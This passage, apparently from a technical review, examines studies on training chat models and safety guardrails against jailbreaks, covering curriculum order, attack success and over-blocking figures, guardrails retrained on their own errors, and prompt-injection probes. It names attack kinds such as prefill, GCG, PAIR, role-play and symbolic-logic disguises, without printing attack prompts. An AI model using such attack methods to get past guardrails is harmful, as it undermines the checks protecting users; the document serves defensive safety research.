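| 3B, before training | 20.1% | 6.5% | 14.3% | 21.8% | 5.1% |
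| 3B, Control | 11.8% | 6.2% | 17.6% | 28.1% | 4.1% |
| 3B, Hard | 1.1% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 94.1% | 55.1% |
| 3B, Random | 0.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 92.3% | 43.5% |
| 3B, Hard-Mixed | 3.4% | 1.8% | 66.2% | 72.5% | 19.0% |
| 3B, Random-Mixed | 6.8% | 3.8% | 52.4% | 54.5% | 13.7% |

When the training data contained no harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, both orders nearly eliminated successful attacks, but the models learned to refuse most such prompts and a third to a half of ordinary harmless ones. The control raised refusals by at most 10 percentage points, so the harmful training prompts caused most of the increase, rather than fine-tuning itself.

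In these unmixed versions, hardest-first training did one point better than random order on the 8B model and slightly worse on the 3B model. So few attacks succeeded under either order that there was little room for a difference.

Mixing in the look-alikes made the difference easier to measure. After training on the hardest half of the pool, 5.1% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the 8B model, compared with 7.9% after training on a random half. For the 3B model, the figures were 3.4% and 6.8%. But both models also refused more of the look-alikes after training on the hardest half. The 8B model refused 49.0%, compared with 30.0% for the random half, and the 3B model refused 66.2%, compared with 52.4%.

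Gupta and colleagues suggest that a random half, which includes easier attacks, may teach the model to draw finer distinctions. Alternatively, harder prompts may push the model further towards refusing. The model often gives harmful replies to them, so it has to change more to give harmless ones consistently. A random half might push it just as far with more passes through the data.

### Comparing at the same rate of over-blocking

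Lower attack success that comes with more refusals is little evidence of improvement, just as when a guardrail's threshold is changed, so a fair comparison requires equal rates of over-blocking. A chat model has no threshold to adjust, but the published figures allow a rough version of this comparison.

Suppose an operator sent each request to one of the two models trained on random halves, choosing between them by chance. Sending 39% of requests to the unmixed 8B model and the rest to the Random-Mixed one would produce refusals on 49.0% of WildJailbreak look-alikes, the same as Hard-Mixed. The combined attack success rate would be

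$$0.61 \times 7.9\% + 0.39 \times 3.1\% \approx 6.0\%$$

Hard-Mixed scored 5.1%, so its advantage at the same rate of over-blocking is 0.9 points instead of 2.8. The table shows the same calculation for the other model and for WildGuardMix, with the odds set to match Hard-Mixed's refusals on each collection's look-alikes.

| Model and attacks | Random-Mixed | The two random models combined | Hard-Mixed |
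| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, WildJailbreak | 7.9% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| 3B, WildJailbreak | 6.8% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| 8B, WildGuardMix | 4.4% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| 3B, WildGuardMix | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.8% |

About 60% to 90% of the gap disappears. Training one model on a random half with fewer look-alikes would probably do better than this and shrink the advantage further.

However, at the odds used for WildJailbreak, the combined models would refuse about 24% of plain harmless prompts at either size, while Hard-Mixed refuses 14.3% at 8B and 19.0% at 3B. So the hardest half seems to have some advantage, but it's considerably smaller than in the headline figures.

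### What the halfway checkpoint leaves open

At the halfway point, Hard and Random have trained on different halves of the pool and in different kinds of order. Hard goes from the hardest prompts down to ones with a failure rate of about 9% on the 8B model, while Random mixes all difficulties throughout. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models entirely to which half each trained on, but the order could also contribute. Selection probably accounts for more of the difference, since Random has trained on only about half of the hardest prompts by then, but the experiment doesn't measure how much more.

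Random also benefits from selection. Both sets come from the eligible pool, from which the researchers had already removed the prompts that never drew a harmful reply (more than 2,600 for the 8B model). A team without failure rates would have to use a random sample of the original 5,000 prompts, and the researchers didn't train on one. The benefit of measuring failure rates could therefore be larger than the gap between the two sets.

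Comparing the models at the end of the run would come closer to testing order alone, because each would have trained on the whole pool once. The paper doesn't report this comparison. The training files cover the whole pool, and the researchers saved a checkpoint every 50 prompts, so the finished models may well exist.

Even that comparison would have a complication, because the learning rate falls during training. After a short warm-up, it follows a cosine curve:

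$$\text{rate}(t) = \frac{\text{peak}}{2}\,\big(1 + \cos(\pi t)\big)$$

Here t runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. The learning rate is about half its peak at the halfway point, and the first half of the run accounts for about 81% of the sum of the learning rates over all updates. Hard trains on the harder half of the pool first, so that half gets about 81% of the total, compared with about 50% in Random. Training on the hardest cases first would therefore also give them more weight, and a model could benefit from that weighting even if order made no difference. A constant learning rate would remove this confound.

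The researchers acknowledge as a caveat that they chose the halfway cut-off after looking at the distribution of failure rates. They argue that the remaining prompts are too easy to teach the model much. They report that 76% of the easier half drew at most 3 harmful replies out of 64 on the 8B model, but their published counts give 62%. With either figure, the argument applies only to Hard. The second half of Random still contains about half of the hardest prompts, so stopping halfway prevents the model from training on them.

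Stopping early doesn't save much work either. Scoring one model's prompts took 960,000 verdicts from the judges, on top of generating the replies. Training on the rest of the pool would have added only about 120 updates to an unmixed run. A team that has already scored its prompts has little reason to skip those updates, unless the extra training increases over-blocking.

### One run against familiar attacks

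The percentages for WildJailbreak's look-alikes all correspond to whole numbers out of 210 prompts, and the mixed versions differ by 40 prompts on the 8B model and 29 on the 3B model. Those differences are too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. But the researchers trained each version with a single random seed, so a second training run might not give the same gap.

Control, which used ordinary harmless prompts and no safety examples, cut the 3B model's attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 20.1% to 11.8%. At the Control checkpoint with as many updates as the mixed versions, the rate was 15.7%. If training unrelated to safety can shift the rate by several points, a gap of about three points between two single runs is weak evidence. The similar gap on the other model makes it more convincing, though both models are from the Llama 3 family and most of their 5,000 starting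 prompts were probably easy or hard for similar reasons.

As with MAGIC, the same models judged both the training data and the tests. Three guardrail models measured the failure rates, approved the replies used for training and scored the final results. Their blind spots affect Hard and Random alike, but could make all the trained versions look safer than they are.

The test attacks also resemble the ones used in training. WildJailbreak's test prompts are new prompts from a known source, which is the easiest of the four kinds of "unseen". WildGuardMix is a different collection, but many of the same researchers built it, so I wouldn't count it as a new attack family without checking how its disguises differ. The third safety test, ClearHarm, contains clearly harmful requests, and every version trained on harmful prompts scored between 0% and 1.7%. None of the attackers adapted to the finished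 models.

The researchers also tested each prompt only once, with the model always choosing its most likely next word. When they sampled 64 replies per prompt, the 8B model gave at least one harmful reply to 48% of the original 5,000 prompts, so an attacker who kept trying would succeed far more often than the single-attempt rates suggest. The published results don't include the trained models' failure rates under repeated sampling.

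### From easy to hard, over full training runs

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) ordered their cases from easiest to hardest and compared the result with a random order over full training runs. They also trained the kind of model that a guardrail protects, in this case Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. They started from public versions with the safety guardrails removed, which gave harmful replies to 73–94% of the test requests.

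Each training case is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a safe reply and an unsafe one. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the safe reply more likely relative to the unsafe one. Its loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]$$

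where π is the model in training, y⁺ and y⁻ are the safe and unsafe replies, and β is a constant, set here to 0.1. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy from before training. The margin m measures how much further apart the model puts the two replies than the reference does.

Kumar and colleagues first cleaned the data, keeping 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. In one of their two source collections, 82.2% of the replies marked as preferred were unsafe, because annotators had only chosen the safer of two replies. Without the cleaning, many mislabelled pairs would probably have ended up among the hard ones.

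Difficulty depends on the model being trained. Before training, the model writes one reply to each prompt, and a small encoder embeds that reply along with the pair's safe and unsafe replies. The difficulty score is computed by comparing these three embeddings, not from how often the model fails. In effect, a pair is easy if the model's reply already resembles the safe reply more than the unsafe one. The score takes little compute, but it is noisy because it relies on a single sampled reply, and a reply can resemble the safe one without being safe.

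The experiment compares five ways of using the pairs:

- Standard DPO shuffles them.
- Sequential goes through them from easiest to hardest.
- Sqrt-Competence samples from a growing pool that starts with the easiest 1% and gradually takes in harder pairs.
- Curri-DPO divides them into three stages of increasing difficulty, shuffles each stage, and replaces the reference model with the current model between stages.
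- Staged-Competence, the proposed method, uses the same stages and reference updates, with a growing pool inside each stage.

The table gives averages from single runs in the first version of the paper. The first three columns of numbers cover three sets of harmful requests not used in training. The other three cover the GCG attack and a prefill attack, which makes the model continue from the opening words of a harmful answer.

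| Training | Llama, harmful replies | Qwen, harmful replies | Yi, harmful replies | Llama, attack success | Qwen, attack success | Yi, attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard DPO | 23.6% | 32.9% | 8.8% | 35.1% | 39.3% | 19.2% |
| Sequential | 12.2% | 25.7% | 3.3% | 24.4% | 39.5% | 13.0% |
| Sqrt-Competence | 14.6% | 33.4% | 3.2% | 22.4% | 43.3% | 10.1% |
| Curri-DPO | 17.1% | 23.0% | 4.5% | 27.0% | 27.3% | 13.8% |
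| Staged-Competence | 11.4% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 16.3% | 12.3% | 5.4% |

Sequential and Standard DPO use the same pairs for the same number of passes, so comparing them tests order alone. The easy-to-hard order reduced harmful replies on all three models. It also reduced attack success on Llama and Yi, but not on Qwen. This is decent evidence that order can matter, at least for models that start with no safety training.

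The much larger gain from Staged-Competence on Qwen is harder to attribute to order. Its growing pool can change how often the model trains on each pair, and it also replaces the reference model, which has a substantial effect of its own. In DPO, the strength of the push on a pair is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The strength is about 0.05 when m reaches 3. Replacing the reference model with the current model returns m to 0 and raises the strength to 0.5, about ten times as much, so the model can move much further from its starting point than standard DPO would easily allow. A version with three stages of randomly assigned pairs and the same reference updates would separate this effect from that of sorting by difficulty, but it isn't among the five.

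### Results with three seeds and adaptive attacks

A revised version of the paper repeats the training with three seeds. On average, the rate of harmful replies to unseen requests was 13.6 percentage points lower with Staged-Competence than with standard DPO, and the success rate over five attacks was 16.5 points lower.

| Model | Standard DPO, five attacks | Staged-Competence, five attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
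| Llama 3 8B | 33.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.0% | 31.2% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 30.8% | 8.8% |

These tests are harder than the ones for Self-Mined Hardness. Three of the attacks, including PAIR, adapt to each finished model, so they belong to the hardest of the four kinds of "unseen". On Yi, the success rate of an attack that searches for an effective string of characters fell from 38.3% to 5.8%. PAIR showed no clear difference on Llama. The adaptive attacks covered only 40 requests each and had tight limits (PAIR got ten revisions per request), so a more persistent attacker would probably do better against both versions. GCG did not adapt to the finished models, because the researchers generated its strings against the original safety-trained models and reused them.

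Across the three seeds, GCG's success rate against Staged-Competence had a standard deviation of 5.8 points on Qwen and 1.1 points on Yi. Gupta and colleagues used a different method and different starting models, so their runs may vary less. But if their standard deviation is close to 5.8 points, chance alone could produce their gap of about three points.

Over-blocking looks negligible in these experiments, with at most 1.1% of XSTest prompts refused after Staged-Competence. But a model can do well on XSTest's plainly worded questions and still refuse many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In the Self-Mined Hardness results, the 8B Hard-Mixed model refused 14.3% of plain harmless prompts but about half of these look-alikes. Kumar and colleagues would need a similar test to rule out the same problem.

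The gains also depend on the starting model. Staged-Competence reduced harmful replies by 1.5 points on the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 13 points on the 4-billion model and 29 points on the 8-billion model. When the researchers started from the ordinary safety-trained versions of their three main models, standard DPO already left few harmful replies, and the largest improvement was from 6.7% to 3.8%, for Llama on one collection. They didn't report results under jailbreak attacks for those versions, where a safety-trained model would have more room to improve.

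### Hard first or easy first?

The two papers' results don't conflict, although the papers seem to recommend opposite orders. Self-Mined Hardness compares models trained on different cases, and the model trained on more of the hard ones does better. The easy-to-hard models in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* also train on all the hard cases, but later. Both results are consistent with hard cases being useful and easy cases being a good place to start.

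The starting models may also explain part of the difference. A model without safety training may have to learn to refuse obvious requests before it can learn from subtle ones. The Llama models in Self-Mined Hardness never gave a harmful reply to about half of the 5,000 disguised prompts, so they had already passed that stage. Neither paper tests this explanation, and comparing their results can't test it either, because the papers also differ in many other ways, including the loss, the measure of difficulty and the kind of prompt.

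Running both easiest-first and hardest-first orders in both settings would help show whether the direction matters. Kumar and colleagues did not include a hard-to-easy run, so their experiment doesn't show that starting with easy pairs is what helps. If that order also beat shuffling, the benefit would more likely come from grouping pairs of similar difficulty. For the safety-trained Llama models, the equivalent test would be an easiest-first run over the whole eligible pool, with a constant learning rate and several seeds, alongside the hardest-first and random runs.

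## What happens when a guardrail is trained on its own errors?

The experiments on hardest-first and easiest-first order used chat models, but researchers at Sangfor, NVIDIA and Ant Group have used a guardrail's own errors to choose its training cases. Sangfor found that training only on hard cases works worse than mixing in some easy ones. The other two teams report modest gains, but it is often unclear whether choosing cases this way caused them.

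### From a missed attack to a new version

Ming and colleagues call their system SESG, short for Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails. Sangfor has used it since April 2026 to update a guardrail that it sells to other companies. A round works like this:

1. Sangfor's security team confirms that the deployed guardrail fails on a new threat, then writes a description and collects at least 30 examples. The threat can be a new disguise for familiar requests or a harmful topic missing from the training data.
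2. Several large language models write about 4,000 new cases, roughly half of them harmless. For a new disguise, they apply it to plain requests that already have labels. For a new topic, they write harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subject.
3. A checking program compares each label with the description of the threat and sends faulty cases back.
4. The deployed guardrail judges each remaining case eight times, and its errors determine which cases the program keeps.
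5. A fresh copy of the base model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, trains on these cases and on the cases kept in earlier rounds.
6. If the new version has an F1 of at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat, and no earlier threat has dropped by more than 5 points, it replaces the deployed one. If its F1 is below 90, the system writes new data. In all other cases it adds a stage of reinforcement learning.

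A round takes about 16 hours, or 24 with the reinforcement learning stage, and needs about two hours of human work. Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours. From April to June 2026, SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and the security team took over.

Two of the eight authors work for Sangfor, and the lead author did the work as an intern there. The company also supplied the traffic, the training data and most of the test cases. The researchers have released the test sets, so outsiders can at least run other guardrails on them.

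### Which cases the system keeps

A case counts as hard if the deployed guardrail gets it wrong at least once in eight tries, or if its average confidence in its verdicts is 0.8 or lower. All other cases count as easy.

This is a loose definition of "hard", because eight tries often include an error even on fairly easy cases. The sampling also seems unnecessary. The guardrail gives its verdict in the first word of its output, so a single run would be enough to measure the failure rate.

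The program keeps every hard case and some of the easy ones. If H is the number of hard cases with a given label and E the number of easy ones, it keeps

$$H + \min(\rho H,\; E)$$

cases with that label. The rate ρ is 0.5 for the label that the guardrail handles better and 0.25 for the other.

Suppose a guardrail misses most harmful requests about gambling but rarely flags harmless ones. Most of the hard cases will then be harmful. The program adds one easy harmful case for every four hard harmful ones and one easy harmless case for every two hard harmless ones, which makes the set slightly less lopsided.

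Ming and colleagues tested the rule on gambling and on role-play, where the original guardrail, v0, makes opposite mistakes. It misses 57% of the harmful gambling requests, while on role-play it flags 67% of the harmless prompts. They publish only the total size of each training set, but the formula makes it possible to work out the mix of labels. For gambling, there are 2,080 hard cases, and the rule adds 660 easy ones. If h of the hard cases are harmful and b are harmless, then

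$$h + b = 2080, \qquad \frac{h}{4} + \frac{b}{2} = 660$$

so h is 1,520 and b is 560. The "share harmful" column comes from this kind of calculation, and the other figures are the published ones. "Reversed" means that the program used the higher rate for the label that the guardrail handles worse.

| Threat and training set | New cases | Share harmful | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
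| Gambling, v0 | none | – | 42.58% | 17.79% | 52.42 |
| Gambling, full batch | 4,000 | about 50% | 96.92% | 2.01% | 97.32 |
| Gambling, hard cases only | 2,080 | 73% | 89.92% | 8.77% | 90.06 |
| Gambling, chosen mix | 2,740 | 69% | 98.88% | 1.50% | 98.61 |
| Gambling, reversed | 2,980 | 77% | 96.64% | 8.02% | 94.00 |
| Role-play, v0 | none | – | 97.38% | 66.87% | 84.12 |
| Role-play, full batch | 4,000 | about 50% | 97.62% | 1.40% | 98.46 |
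| Role-play, hard cases only | 1,674 | 34% | 89.37% | 3.11% | 89.37 |
| Role-play, chosen mix | 2,235 | 38% | 97.70% | 1.71% | 98.44 |
| Role-play, reversed | 2,368 | 30% | 95.32% | 1.40% | 97.26 |

The shares for gambling are approximate. The reversed set would need about 2,280 harmful cases, more than a balanced batch of 4,000 contains.

The role-play F1 of 89.37 for training on hard cases alone is probably a copying error, since it equals the recall. Calculating F1 from the recall, the false positive rate and the size of the test set gives about 93.6. Leaving out the easy cases would then lower the role-play F1 by about 5 points instead of 9.

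### Why hard cases alone do worse

Ming and colleagues attribute the result to the guardrail's tendency to make one kind of error more than the other. If most of its errors are harmful requests that it missed, a training set made up of those errors will consist mostly of harmful requests. A new model trained on that set can learn that prompts of this kind are usually harmful, whatever they ask for, and may then flag harmless ones.

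The role-play results fit this explanation well. The original guardrail flagged two thirds of the harmless prompts and missed fewer than 3% of the harmful ones. The version trained on hard cases alone flagged only 3% of the harmless prompts but missed nearly 11% of the harmful ones. The results from the reversed sets also fit, since adding more harmful cases produced more false alarms for gambling, and adding more harmless ones produced more misses for role-play.

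But the balance of labels can't be the whole explanation. On gambling, the version trained only on hard cases produces more false positives and more false negatives than the one trained on the full batch. The chosen mix also lowers the harmful share only slightly, from 73% to 69%, yet it cuts the false positive rate from 8.77% to 1.50%.

This may be partly because each round trains a new model from the base version, which hasn't yet learned the cases that the deployed guardrail handles easily. Older training data will teach the new model some of what the deployed one had learned, but not necessarily how to apply it to the new threat.

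Size is another possible explanation, because the set of hard cases is about a quarter smaller than the chosen mix. Size can't explain why the reversed sets did worse, since they are larger than the chosen ones. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of adding easy cases to the hard ones from the effect of adding any cases.

The chosen mix matches the full batch with 56% to 69% of the data. On gambling it scores 1.3 points higher, but that is a difference of nine verdicts on 756 test messages, from what appears to be a single training run. A random sample of 2,740 cases would have been a useful control. If it had done equally well, that would have shown that the full batch was larger than necessary and that measuring the errors added nothing.

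### Threats that the guardrail had not trained on yet

SESG's history can be used to test whether training on one threat helps with others. Sangfor added six threats one at a time, and Ming and colleagues ran every version on all six test sets. Each threat except the first therefore has a score from a version trained on at least one other new threat but not yet on that one. The last column gives the F1 of a guardrail that flags everything, calculated from the number of harmful and harmless cases in each set.

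| Threat, in order of training | v0 | Last version before training on it | First version trained on it | Flagging everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False claims about territory | 21.56 | 24.62 | 98.98 | 69.38 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 60.96 | 70.00 | 99.21 | 82.05 |
| Gambling | 52.42 | 59.97 | 98.61 | 64.15 |
| Role-play | 84.13 | 87.33 | 98.44 | 79.67 |
| Mathematical obfuscation | 57.95 | 68.67 | 97.00 | 62.43 |

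Mathematical obfuscation, which hides a request in equations and symbols, was the last threat the guardrail was trained on. F1 on this threat rose by 10.7 points over five rounds of training on other threats, then by another 28.3 points after one round of training on the threat itself. The other threats show the same pattern, with smaller gains before direct training (3 to 9 points) than from it (11 to 74 points).

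The early gains may not reflect better recognition of harm. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 62.43 on mathematical obfuscation, which is higher than v0's, so a guardrail could have gained a few points just by flagging more of these prompts. Recall and false positive rates for each version would show whether this happened, but the version history contains only F1.

A second test set provides a partial check. It contains 500 English prompts that the researchers made with LogicBreak, a published attack that rewrites requests in symbolic logic. All of them are harmful, so there can be no false alarms, and F1 depends only on recall R:

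$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R}$$

Converted this way, the scores give a recall of 56% for v0, 64% for v1, 55% for v2 and 63% for v5. If the earlier rounds had taught the guardrail to detect attacks disguised with symbols, recall should have risen more steadily.

After direct training, recall on LogicBreak reached 86%, so the guardrail still missed about one attack in seven. The F1 of 92.36 understates this miss rate. Still, LogicBreak is a separate method in the same family, and SESG never trained on its prompts, so the guardrail didn't just memorize Sangfor's examples.

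The scores above 95 in the "first version" column also need some caution, because they partly result from how SESG chooses its versions. It deploys a version only if that version scores at least 95 on the new threat, and the router appears to use the same scores that the researchers publish.

Repeated updating doesn't seem to have damaged the guardrail's general ability. On six public tests, v6 scores between 0.2 points lower and 3 points higher than v0. On all six threats, v6 also beats *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which updates its guardrail only when an input looks unlike its training data.

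### When reinforcement learning favours the known threats

Two of the six rounds fell short of 95 and went through the extra stage of reinforcement learning, which uses GRPO on the accumulated data from all rounds. The guardrail judges each case eight times, and the penalty for a wrong verdict grows with the share of wrong verdicts on that case, so training puts the most weight on the cases the current model gets wrong most often. The penalty is also larger for missing a harmful case than for raising a false alarm.

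Ming and colleagues measured the role-play version, v5, before and after this stage.

| Test set | Before the stage | After the stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classical-Chinese rewriting | 93.76 | 96.41 |
| False claims about territory | 97.62 | 98.99 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 97.59 | 99.21 |
| Gambling | 97.03 | 99.03 |
| Role-play | 93.46 | 98.44 |
| Mathematical obfuscation (not yet trained on) | 73.19 | 68.67 |

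The stage improved v5's performance on all five threats in its training data but worsened it on mathematical obfuscation, which had not yet been added. Before the stage, v5 had gained 6.6 points over v4 on that threat, and it then lost 4.5 of them. Ming and colleagues discuss the gains on the trained threats but not this loss.

In the first round, the same stage raised the guardrail's F1 on classical-Chinese rewriting, the threat it was trained on, from 92.65 to 96.65. F1 on dangerous safety advice, which wasn't in the training data yet, also rose, from 69.35 to 71.29. That test set has only 184 cases, so the small rise is weak evidence, but it does mean that the loss at v5 doesn't always happen.

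The heavier penalty for misses could explain the loss, because it would push the guardrail to flag more uncertain inputs, which probably include unfamiliar equations. Alternatively, the stage may have made the guardrail rely more on features of the threats it had already trained on. In either case, testing only on those threats would have shown a clear improvement.

### Training again on the borderline cases

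SESG keeps all the guardrail's errors, including cases it gets wrong every time. Sreedhar and colleagues, at NVIDIA, leave out the cases their guardrail always gets wrong because the labels might be wrong. Their guardrail is an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It learned to do this from reasoning that a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote for cases in the WildGuardMix collection.

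After this training, the guardrail judged every training prompt four times. It got 85% of them right all four times. The researchers picked the ones it got right two or three times, added extra copies of them to the original training set, and ran a second round of supervised fine-tuning.

The reported gain is 0.5%. The table lists average F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, for tests of prompts and of replies.

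| Training | Prompts | Replies | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full training set, one round | 84.6 | 83.6 | 84.1 |
| 5,000 random cases, one round | 85.2 | 83.0 | 84.2 |
| Second round with extra copies of difficult cases | 84.9 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| Trained to answer both with and without reasoning | 84.9 | 84.4 | 84.7 |

This gain is weak evidence that selecting difficult cases helps, because the guardrail in the last row came within 0.1 points of the second-round model without any selection by difficulty. It was trained on a random half of the cases with reasoning and on the other half without it, and its figures are for verdicts given without reasoning.

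Chance could also account for much of the gain. When Sreedhar and colleagues trained four guardrails on different random sets of 5,000 cases, their averages had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. They also didn't run a second round without the extra copies, so the improvement may come from longer training.

Choosing better training cases may have had little room to improve scores on these tests, because most of the data added almost nothing. The guardrail trained on 5,000 random cases did as well as the one trained on the full set, and training on only 500 cases still gave an average of 82.8.

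The researchers then tried GRPO on the difficult cases. These should have suited it, because the guardrail gets them wrong about 25% to 50% of the time, so most groups of answers should contain both right and wrong ones. They varied the learning rate, the group size, the sampling randomness and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They also tried different penalties for misses and false alarms, because their reinforcement-trained models tended to miss more of the harmful cases.

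Every version did worse than supervised fine-tuning. The best one started from the guardrail trained on 5,000 random cases. It gained 1% on one test of replies and lost 1% to 2% on all the others, for an average loss of 1.1%.

This loss differs from Sangfor's because SESG's reinforcement stage improved results on the kinds of cases it trained on, whereas NVIDIA's guardrail got worse even on the WildGuardMix test set, which comes from the same source as its training data. Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that GRPO has trouble improving a guardrail that has already learned from a strong teacher. The reward may contribute because it depends on the final label. A right verdict reached by poor reasoning earns as much as a well-reasoned one, so training could weaken the reasoning that the teacher supplied.

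### Separate treatment for failed and unstable cases

Ant Group's *DT-Guard*, from July 2026, trains a 4-billion-parameter guardrail using a different method for each kind of error. The guardrail trains partly on written reasoning but outputs only labels when in use: the user's intent, the category of risk and the final safety verdict.

After a first round of supervised training, the model judges each training case three times. The results determine what happens next:

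- If all three verdicts are right, the case gets no further training.
- If all three are wrong, the case goes into a second round of supervised training, with written reasoning that leads to the correct label. The model has produced no right answer that training could reinforce, so it needs an example.
- If the verdicts are mixed, each right answer forms a preference pair with a wrong one. The model then trains on these pairs with DPO, the preference method from the easy-to-hard experiments.

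The average F1 over 17 tests, with prompts and replies weighted equally, rose from 86.0 after the first round to 86.4 after training on failed cases and 87.8 after the preference stage. The table also shows results for four of the ten prompt tests. Sorry-Bench and S-Eval measure how well the guardrail catches harmful requests, while XSTest and ToxicChat contain many harmless prompts.

| Stage | All prompt tests | All reply tests | XSTest | ToxicChat | Sorry-Bench | S-Eval |
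| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First round, no reasoning in training | 86.3 | 84.8 | 87.4 | 66.5 | 79.8 | 90.9 |
| First round, some reasoning in training | 85.9 | 86.0 | 93.6 | 72.3 | 70.2 | 84.2 |
| After training on always-failed cases | 86.5 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 66.0 | 81.8 | 90.1 |
| After preference pairs | 88.6 | 87.0 | 92.9 | 69.7 | 84.6 | 94.3 |

Training on the cases the model always failed raised its scores for catching harmful requests and lowered its scores on the tests with many harmless prompts. On all four tests, this training brought the model back to within about two points of the version trained without reasoning. A guardrail that had merely become more likely to flag prompts would produce much the same pattern, so the small rise in the average score is weak evidence that the model learned to judge these cases better.

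The preference stage is more convincing because it raised all four scores at once, which a change in how often the model flags can't easily do. Each pair contrasts a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt, so the data include both missed violations and false alarms, and the model can't fix both just by flagging more or less.

Nearly all of the increase on prompts since the first round comes from Sorry-Bench and S-Eval, while the other eight tests improved by 0.2 points on average. Scores on those two had dropped sharply when the researchers added reasoning to the training data, so the later stages partly recovered earlier losses. Compared with the version trained without reasoning, the finished guardrail scores 2.3 points higher on prompts and 2.2 higher on replies, and the gains are spread more evenly.

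The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of cases, because both later stages add training and the preference stage (DPO) changes the loss too. Another supervised round on the unstable cases would have shown whether DPO matters, and extra supervised training on the same number of random cases would have tested the effect of selecting unstable ones.

An earlier guardrail used almost the same preference stage and gained less from it. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained guardrails with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write out their reasoning. They then built preference pairs from cases where the sampled answers gave mixed verdicts. They weighted each pair between 0.8 and 1.2 depending on how many of those answers were wrong, so the hardest cases counted at most 1.5 times as much as the easiest.

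Training on pairs from the guardrail's own answers raised average F1 by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Adding cases that three other versions of the guardrail found difficult brought the gain to between 0.7 and 1.0 points. The researchers didn't train a version that weighted all cases equally, so their results don't show whether giving harder cases more weight helped.

### How many of the errors are real

All these methods assume that the guardrail is wrong when its verdict disagrees with the label. Liu and colleagues checked this assumption for GuardReasoner. They sampled verdicts that counted as errors in the public test sets and asked three people to relabel those cases. The annotators agreed 93.8% of the time, and a majority vote settled the rest.

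With the corrected labels, the 8-billion-parameter guardrail's F1 on prompts rose from 81.09 to 89.92. That is roughly the increase you would expect if half of its apparent errors were mistakes in the labels.

The true share is probably lower. The annotators could read the guardrail's verdict and explanation, which may have persuaded them in doubtful cases. They also checked only cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with the label, so nobody corrected the cases where both were wrong. GPT-4o gained only 3.3 points from the same corrections, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 gained 0.9.

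Even a much lower share would matter for a team that trains on its guardrail's errors. These labels were in test sets, but many guardrails are also trained on the training data from two of the datasets, ToxicChat and WildGuardMix, whose training labels may well have similar problems.

The risk of learning from wrong labels is greatest for methods that concentrate on cases the guardrail always gets wrong. *DT-Guard* reduces this risk by checking the labels before training. A large language model, GLM-5.1, labelled every case again. When its label differed from the original, it gave three more verdicts. If all three agreed, experts reviewed the change, and if they were split, the case was labelled "borderline". This should remove many careless labels, but the guardrail can still learn mistakes that both GLM-5.1 and the original annotators made.

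In a separate experiment on their small guardrail at Apple, Ilin and colleagues discarded suspicious cases instead. They used a training loss that made likely label errors stand out as a group with unusually high loss, then removed that group. F1 rose on all four test sets, including from 49.2 to 58.9 on ToxicChat and from 82.9 to 86.7 on WildGuardMix. The area under the precision–recall curve fell slightly on two of the four, so part of the F1 gain may come from a shift in how readily the guardrail flags prompts.

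## How can a guardrail learn known attacks instead of harm?

A guardrail trained on its own errors can get better at those cases without getting better at recognising harm, even if every label is right. It may learn the style of the attacks, or only the attacks that one generator can produce. It may also forget older attacks as it learns new ones. If the test set resembles the training data, the scores won't show these problems.

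### When a style stands for harm

Suppose a training pool contains 1,000 harmful role-plays and 500 harmless ones. The current guardrail misses 40% of the harmful role-plays and flags 4% of the harmless ones, so its errors are 400 harmful role-plays and 20 harmless ones. Harmful role-plays make up 67% of the full pool but 95% of the errors. A guardrail trained only on these errors can get nearly all of them right by flagging every role-play.

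Testing a guardrail on other role-plays from the same pool won't reliably show whether it has learned the style instead of the harm, because most of those role-plays are harmful too. Developers have to vary the style and the harm separately. A guardrail that has learned the style will flag a harmless request written as a role-play, and it may miss a harmful request written in plain words.

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) ran both tests on probes that detect prompt injections in what an agent reads. Probes are small classifiers whose input is a model's internal activity instead of its text. In the usual training data, the harmless cases are other moments in the same attacked conversations, so a probe can separate them from the injections by position in the conversation, the amount of text or the formatting of the injected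 block.

These cues are so strong that a classifier given only seven numbers about position and length scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on the usual test. A score of 1 means that every attack ranks above every harmless case, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The probes scored 0.97 or more, so the test barely distinguished them from a classifier that received none of the content.

Kale and Vishwanath then added harmless cases that match the attacks. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A look-alike keeps the injection's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also added attacks in plain text, so that formatting alone wouldn't predict the label. The table gives the median share of each kind of case that the probes flagged across six models, in applications the probes had trained on.

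| Probe and training data | Clean twins | Harmless look-alikes | Harmless instructions | Plain-text attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
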